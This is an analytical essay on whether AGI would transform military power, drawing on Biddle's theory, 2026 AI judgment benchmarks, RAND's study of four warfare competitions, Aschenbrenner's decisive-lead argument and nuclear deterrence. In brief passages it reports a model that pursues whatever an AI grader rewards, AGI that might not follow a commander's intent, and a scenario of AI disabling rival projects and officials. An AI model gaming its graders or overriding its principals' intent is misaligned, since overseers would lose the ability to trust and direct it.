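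He also says that drones are one of the hardest applications, and that software alone is easier to build and spread. An AI planner needs no airframe, battery or catapult. War on the Rocks reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies allowed to supply frontier AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff to evaluate the models. However, military units may not use new software as soon as they have access to it. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

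The premise that militaries absorb new technology slowly is therefore strong for today's AI, at least in peacetime and for physical machines. An AGI doing a staff officer's work would avoid the industrial obstacles, but commanders would still need to trust it and units would still need to be able to carry out its plans.

Even then, slow adoption reduces AGI's effect on a war only if both sides are slow. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic 2026) argues that America's difficulty is institutional, and that scarcity pushes its adversaries toward choices that make them deadlier than America's well-funded procurement allows it to be. An army that took ten years to adopt AGI might face one that took two, and that gap could decide a battle, as differences in skill have.

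### Testing whether judgment stays human

The premise about judgment is partly a claim about what AI can do, so experiments can test it. Two 2026 benchmarks measure judgment in scientific research, where people also have to choose what to try before they know what will work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. To separate good choices from good programming, the study had the models and experts only design experiments and interpret the results. The same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The study compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

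Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

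These problems were easier to learn from than war, because the score was clear and usually arrived within ten minutes, and no enemy was trying to mislead the researcher. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. If the drop is real and the recent trend continues, newer models would make up for it in about three months. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, which would matter to a commander deciding whether one successful raid proved that a new tactic worked.

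A second benchmark gave the opposite result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the scores differed clearly and the researchers were confident. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

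The gap is hard to interpret. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss their choices, and the reply conceded the point. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research would succeed. But *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the work of human researchers, also found AI behind. Expert reviewers did not know which proposals came from AI, and in their ratings the AI proposals fell furthest behind human papers on expected chance of success.

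In these studies, models did best when someone else had chosen the goal and results quickly showed whether a choice had worked. They did worse when they had to decide which of several projects was worth doing. A drone crew learns within minutes whether its attack worked, while a government may bomb for months without learning whether the enemy is closer to giving in. Current models should therefore be more useful for the crew's decisions than for the government's.

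TasteVal weakens a loose version of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, in which people keep making the difficult decisions because machines only predict. It does not refute the argument itself, because they define judgment as choosing goals and weighing outcomes, and the test supplied the goal. But under that definition, much of what soldiers call judgment is prediction. A general deciding when to commit his reserve is mostly estimating where the main attack will come and whether his troops can get there in time.

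### What a war is for and how to fight it

A government has to decide whether a province is worth 10,000 lives, and it can't do so from data alone. People can keep making such decisions however capable AI becomes, and they have good reason to, since they will live with the result. Goldfarb and Lindsay's premise could therefore hold for AGI for decisions about a war's purpose, but it would hold because people chose to keep those decisions.

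Once a government has set its aims and limits, deciding how to fight depends mostly on what will work. A staff has to choose where to attack, how deep to make a defense and when to give up a forward trench. AGI could, by definition, make these choices. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about machine learning in 2020 and explicitly distinguished it from AGI, so their essay gives little support for the idea that humans must make these decisions.

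Biddle's theory covers only the fighting, so human control over war aims is no reason to discount AGI's effect on the battles it explains.

The two kinds of decision overlap in practice. A commander cannot foresee every decision about how many soldiers to risk for a bridge, or how much danger to civilians a strike on a launcher can justify. Under mission command, a human subordinate fills such gaps by working out what the commander would want. Current models can be poor at this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He also finds that it tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. AGI should be able to understand a commander's intentions, but it might still not follow them.

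Law or caution may also lead armies to keep people in charge of how to fight. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase Steckler calls loose by design. He expects human approval to slow autonomous systems for as long as commanders remain responsible for what those systems do. An hour's review hardly affects an offensive planned for next week, but it may let a mobile launcher escape. An army under pressure would probably stop requiring approval for such urgent strikes first, while keeping it for planned offensives.

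## The case that AGI would supply military skill itself

In Biddle's theory, skill decides battles partly because it is scarce. A government can buy tanks within a few years but needs much longer to train sergeants, captains and staff officers who can use them together with infantry and artillery under fire.

Software would not have this limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has 400 companies but only 40 captains who can run a modern attack, and that each new one takes ten years to train. The other 360 companies will have less capable commanders. A program that could do a good captain's thinking might cost billions to develop, but the army could then run 400 copies and would not have to train replacements. This argument is an inference from two of Biddle's premises, that skill matters greatly and is hard to teach, and from the definition of AGI as software that can plan and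 command. Biddle does not make it himself in *Military Power*.

China's army might be among the first to try using AI to supply military skill. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from Chinese military journals and newspapers. The articles mostly discuss using AI to find and strike targets faster and to improve logistics. But Wang and colleagues think that, as AI improves, the army might use it to make up for weaknesses the army sees in its own commanding officers. They suggest watching for this, but do not report a Chinese plan to do it. The Chinese writers also worry that data is scarce and that commanders understand AI poorly, so the officers who most need AI's help may be the worst at using it.

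### One side, both sides, or advice only

If only one side has AGI that can direct its forces, Biddle's theory predicts lopsided results like those of 1991, when American forces combined skill and technology to exploit Iraqi mistakes. The army with AGI would make fewer mistakes and exploit the enemy's mistakes sooner. Its advantage would be larger against armies that already fight badly than against a skilled human army that hides well and defends in depth.

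A badly led army would probably gain more from AGI than a well-led one. In Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting, the Iraqis gained almost nothing until they corrected both of their mistakes. A reformer who can fix only one weakness at a time may see little improvement for years, but AGI might fix several at once. But the simulated Iraqis shot as well as Americans, so a real army would gain less from better decisions alone.

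Arquilla counts the 2026 air war on Iran as a failure despite America's large advantage in AI, but the war is weak evidence about AGI because people were still in command.

If both sides have AGI of similar quality, skill will no longer separate them. Numbers should then matter more, because the larger army's extra troops will survive long enough to fight. Industrial output should matter more too. If each side starts with 1,000 vehicles and loses 100 a month, but one builds 80 a month and the other 40, they will have 800 and 400 after ten months. Attacking might also become harder for both. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to take once defenders make good use of advanced AI.

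Two armies with the same software might still differ in skill. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* that recent models can solve harder problems when they have more computing power to reason before answering. They ask whether computing could become a decisive resource for national power. An army with ten times as much computing power could have its AGI compare many more plans, at least for decisions that can wait. Its data centers and the power lines that feed them would then be worth attacking.

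AGI might also only advise human troops, who may be unable to carry out its plans. Suppose an attack has five steps, such as stopping the shellfire on time and getting engineers to a minefield, and fails if any step fails. Troops who manage each step 95 percent of the time will succeed in 77 percent of their attacks, but those who manage each step 70 percent of the time will succeed in only 17 percent. If AGI knew its troops' limits, it could propose an attack with two such steps instead, which the weaker troops would complete 49 percent of the time, though it would probably gain less ground. AGI could also train the troops by running more simulated exercises than human instructors have time for. Robots would remove much of the difficulty, because they would not need to be persuaded to leave cover under fire.

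### Numbers against quality in the air

In a January 2026 RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues start from a similar assumption. They ask what happens to war when human brainpower no longer limits what armies can do, and they examine four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and attack against defense in cyberspace.

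For the first contest they use an air battle, which ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes. One side has 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft. The other has 950 cheaper, simpler drones. Lanchester's equations for aimed fire, which analysts call the square law, give these strengths:

- 300 fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000
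- 900 drones: 1 × 900² = 810,000
- 950 drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The fighters are therefore an even match for 900 drones and lose to 950. In that loss, about 304 drones survive, which is the square root of 950² − 900². Against 850 drones, the fighters would win and keep about 99 aircraft. Near the balance point, a small change in numbers decides which force destroys the other.

The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. By the square law, three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have offset that. Heitzenrater and colleagues think a ninefold advantage in quality is probably about the largest any side can have over a sophisticated opponent.

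Relying on numbers used to cost more than relying on quality. To offset ninefold quality, a side needs three times as many aircraft, so it saves money only if each one costs less than a third as much. ScienceBlog reports that China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost about a third less than 300 J-20s. If both sides spent the same amount, the J-20s would have to be about 22 times as effective to match the robotic fighters, since 4.7 squared is about 22. Robotic aircraft also need no ejection seats or pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

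The square law assumes that every aircraft can join the fight at once. If the fighters met the 950 drones in three equal waves, one wave at a time, the fighters would win with about 238 left. So the side with more aircraft still has to get them to the same place at the same time, despite jamming and attacks on its bases. Biddle would call that force employment, and in this example it matters more than whether the side has 850 drones or 950.

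These equations have little historical support as a description of land battle. They imply that a force three times the size of its enemy should suffer about a third as many casualties. The Dupuy Institute looked for that pattern in battles from before the First World War and found little sign of it. The institute has also written about what modelers call the "base of sand" problem, which is that researchers have very little evidence about how combat works. The square law suits air combat better, because aircraft have fewer places to hide. But the RAND example, being about air combat, is outside the kind of war that Biddle set out to explain.

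### Hiding, commanding and defending networks

AI can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. But Heitzenrater and colleagues expect the fog of war to remain and perhaps thicken, because the hiding side can use AI too. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would manage deception much as other software manages an attack. It could move troops while no satellite was overhead, generate false radio traffic, direct decoys and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the enemy's confusion. Armies have often left such work to talented amateurs, as the Allies did when they invented phantom armies before D-Day.

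Suppose an army hides 20 real missile launchers among 180 decoys, and its enemy has 50 missiles. If the enemy cannot tell them apart, it will hit five real launchers on average. If its software can rule out four fifths of the decoys, 36 remain, and it will hit about 18. To bring the number back down to five, the hiding army would have to build another 720 decoys. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much decoys cost and how quickly the enemy's software improves.

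Heitzenrater and colleagues give two reasons why intelligence alone cannot win this contest for the finder. The first is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This may matter less than it seems, because a commander rarely needs a perfect picture. The second, stronger reason is that even superintelligent AI cannot analyze information that nobody has collected. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that American officials are already worried about deception, find the information environment much less transparent than it used to be, and expect AI to make this worse.

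Heitzenrater and colleagues expect mission command to survive AGI, rather than give way to command by one brilliant headquarters or by swarms of machines that decide everything for themselves. They think so because information is the main limit on commanders. A platoon can see that a bridge has collapsed before headquarters hears about it, while headquarters knows about a reserve that the platoon doesn't. AGI at both levels would help each make better use of what it knew, but neither could learn what the other knew while the radio link was down.

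Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, also expects the commander's intent to remain important, but his reason is speed. He thinks AGI could make war too fast for human thought, so victory would depend on commanders who state their intent well and understand AI. They would presumably have little chance to correct a badly worded order once fighting had begun.

Attackers have an advantage in cyberspace because they need to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that defenders must protect. According to ScienceBlog, the study predicts that AI will reduce this advantage by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws. But AI also gives attackers a new target, since an enemy who took over the AI program guarding a network could control the network. AGI could also help attackers exploit existing flaws before it helped defenders remove them, because no military can replace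 all its old software at once.

The study advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Deception and mission command are familiar from the German assaults of 1918, which depended on concealment and on junior leaders who could choose their own routes. Mass fits the modern system less well, because that system is a way of keeping troops alive, and an army of cheap robots could accept losses that no human force would. If 1,000 robots advanced across open ground toward a village and 900 were destroyed, the remaining 100 might still take it.

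Expendable machines would require a bigger change to Biddle's theory than better planning would. Armies accept the slow pace and difficult coordination of the modern system because their soldiers are hard to replace and unwilling to die. With expendable machines, a general could sometimes get past a defense by accepting heavy losses instead. But his side would have to build enough machines, and a defender with cheap weapons could increase those losses.

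### A lead of one to three years

The best-known claim of a decisive military advantage comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It is mainly about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which Aschenbrenner expects to follow soon after AGI because AGI could automate AI research. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the Coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thinks a lead of a few months might be sufficient if progress were fast enough.

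His argument depends mostly on technological invention. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army would go from horses and trenches to tanks within a couple of years, and to stealth aircraft a few years later. His example of what a 20 to 30 year lead can do is the Gulf War. He credits the Coalition's success to guided munitions, stealth, and better sensors, tank sights and aircraft, and notes that it lost only 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

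On Biddle's evidence, technology only partly explains the 1991 result, because the equipment kept Coalition losses so low only against an enemy who made basic mistakes. A purely technological lead over a skilled enemy should therefore produce a less one-sided result. But Aschenbrenner's analogy would be stronger if it included skill. A state whose AI supplied better commanders as well as better weapons would have both advantages that Biddle thinks multiplied each other in 1991.

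Time is a separate problem for the analogy. The Coalition went to war with weapons that were already built and that its crews had trained on for years. A state with superintelligence would start with designs it still had to build. Suppose it is two years ahead of its rival, and each side needs three years to turn new designs into a working force. The leader will have its new force after three years and the rival after five, so slow production delays the leader's advantage without shortening it. But the delay gives the rival three years to copy the designs, prepare countermeasures or attack first.

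Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production and raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy would be 69 percent larger after two years and almost 14 times larger after ten. A short lead would therefore bring a useful but not overwhelming advantage in total output, though a government could expand arms production faster than the rest of the economy. Some of the industrial forecasts in *Situational Awareness* have been fairly accurate. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check, finds its predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. No war has tested the military prediction, so that record cannot confirm it.

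Others have since made similar claims, usually with more hedging. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee that AGI might give the first country to develop it a significant advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Pruet and colleagues name two more examples, *AI 2027*, which examines how rapid progress could make even a small lead decisive, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that the prospect of one state dominating the others would be an unacceptable threat to them. Pruet and colleagues themselves leave open what would enable AI to surpass humans at devising strategy.

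The most extreme version came from a reader of *National Security Is Not International Security*, an online critique of Aschenbrenner's position. The reader accepted that superior technology has rarely been enough to win, but added that "rarely" does not mean "never". If AI progress were fast enough, the leader might remotely shut down every rival AI project and incapacitate the rival's officials before they could respond. Past wars cannot rule this out because none involved anything comparable, but the scenario assumes weapons that nobody knows how to build.

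### Weapons research, cyberattacks and nuclear forces

Biddle's theory explains how armies use the weapons they have, but AGI could also change the weapons. Pruet and colleagues give the example of sensors that detect submarines. If AI made research on these sensors ten times faster from 2030, the next decade would bring a century of progress at the old rate. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. Before the last one was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would already be 50 years beyond the level planners had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's service life.

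Pruet and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and do not predict that research will speed up this much. Some of the work would also be hard to speed up, because engineers have to build sensors and test them at sea. Still, such research is the most direct way AGI could overturn the modern system. It might produce sensors and weapons that terrain cannot defeat, even if AGI were no better at command than the best human generals.

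Aschenbrenner expects superhuman hacking to disable much of an enemy's military. Weisiger agrees that cyberattack is where AGI would most plausibly outperform humans by a wide margin, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenseless. Militaries already disconnect some of their most important systems from outside networks, which leaves software no reliable way to reach them. He also notes that Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine and did not disable the country. Russia's experience is good evidence about what human hackers can do, but weaker evidence about AGI, which might find many more flaws in the systems that have to stay connected.

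Aschenbrenner also thinks a state with superintelligence could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that escaped. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defense. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

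Fearon thinks that even a state with an enormous conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal, because some of the defender's launchers might survive an attack meant to destroy them. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear launchers and an attack destroys each one with 99 percent reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At 99.9 percent reliability, the chance is still about 10 percent. A single wrong assumption by the attacker could also leave many launchers intact. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

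LawAI, an institute that studies AI and the law, concludes that whichever of the United States and China develops AGI first will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence holds. If AGI disrupts deterrence, LawAI argues, everyone will be in danger no matter who wins the race.

Leaders might act on a mistaken belief that a rival's AGI was about to disarm them. Karl Mueller makes this point in the same collection as Fearon, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases a policy on it. Frelinger and Mueller consider a race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting advantage dangerous in itself. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that reaching AGI second would not be a disaster. Both also worked on RAND's study of the four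 contests.

### How enemies and rulers might respond

Weisiger thinks people overestimate how much intelligence can achieve against an enemy who is deliberately unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and breaks through only where the defender has not put his reserve. If the defender places it by tossing a coin, the attacker will break through half the time, however intelligent he is. AGI could improve those odds by finding a third route or working out where the reserve had gone, but some risk would remain. In 1940 the Germans could have lost their armored force in the Ardennes if the Allies had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have come up with the same plan without being able to remove that risk.

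Weisiger applies Biddle's account of defense to AGI in much the same way. Even with perfect plans, an attacker will have great difficulty breaking through defenders who use the modern system. AGI might find the route with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose lives and equipment. This is a strong argument about well-prepared armies, but it does not apply to the many armies that cannot build such a defense. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between those armies and the ones that use AI well. He mainly objects to the idea that AGI would give an equally large advantage over advanced armies.

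He also expects the enemy to attack whatever is working best, as both sides in Ukraine did with drones. An army that relied on AGI-directed swarms would lose many of them and need constant replacements, so its factories and supply lines would limit what the software could do. Early military AGI might also have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 collection, argues that competition makes such blind spots more likely because companies and countries racing each other cut corners on safety and security.

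The ease of copying also works against whoever is ahead. A spy could steal a program that directs an army, whereas Iraq had no way to steal the experience of the American crews who defeated it. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could take the key algorithms, or a finished model, from poorly guarded American laboratories. A thief would still need enough computing power and good equipment to use the program. Even so, other armies might catch up much faster by copying skill than they ever did by training soldiers.

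Some of the obstacles to adopting today's AI would remain. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) expects AI's effect on the military balance to depend partly on organization, culture and doctrine. Heitzenrater and colleagues think the advantage might go to the side that manages the transition best. AGI could help by rewriting manuals and designing exercises, but it could not make officers give up cherished weapons or accept its advice.

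Some rulers may not want AGI to command at all. A dictator who already weakens his army to prevent a coup may be reluctant to trust software that could direct all his forces at once, or the engineers who maintain it. But AGI might also appeal to him, because it could plan combined-arms attacks without giving any general the experience and following needed to overthrow him. That would give him a skilled army without independent officers, which has been hard to achieve since 1918. Losing control of AI does not seem to be a major concern in the Chinese discussion so far, as Wang and colleagues found that Chinese military writers paid little attention to it.
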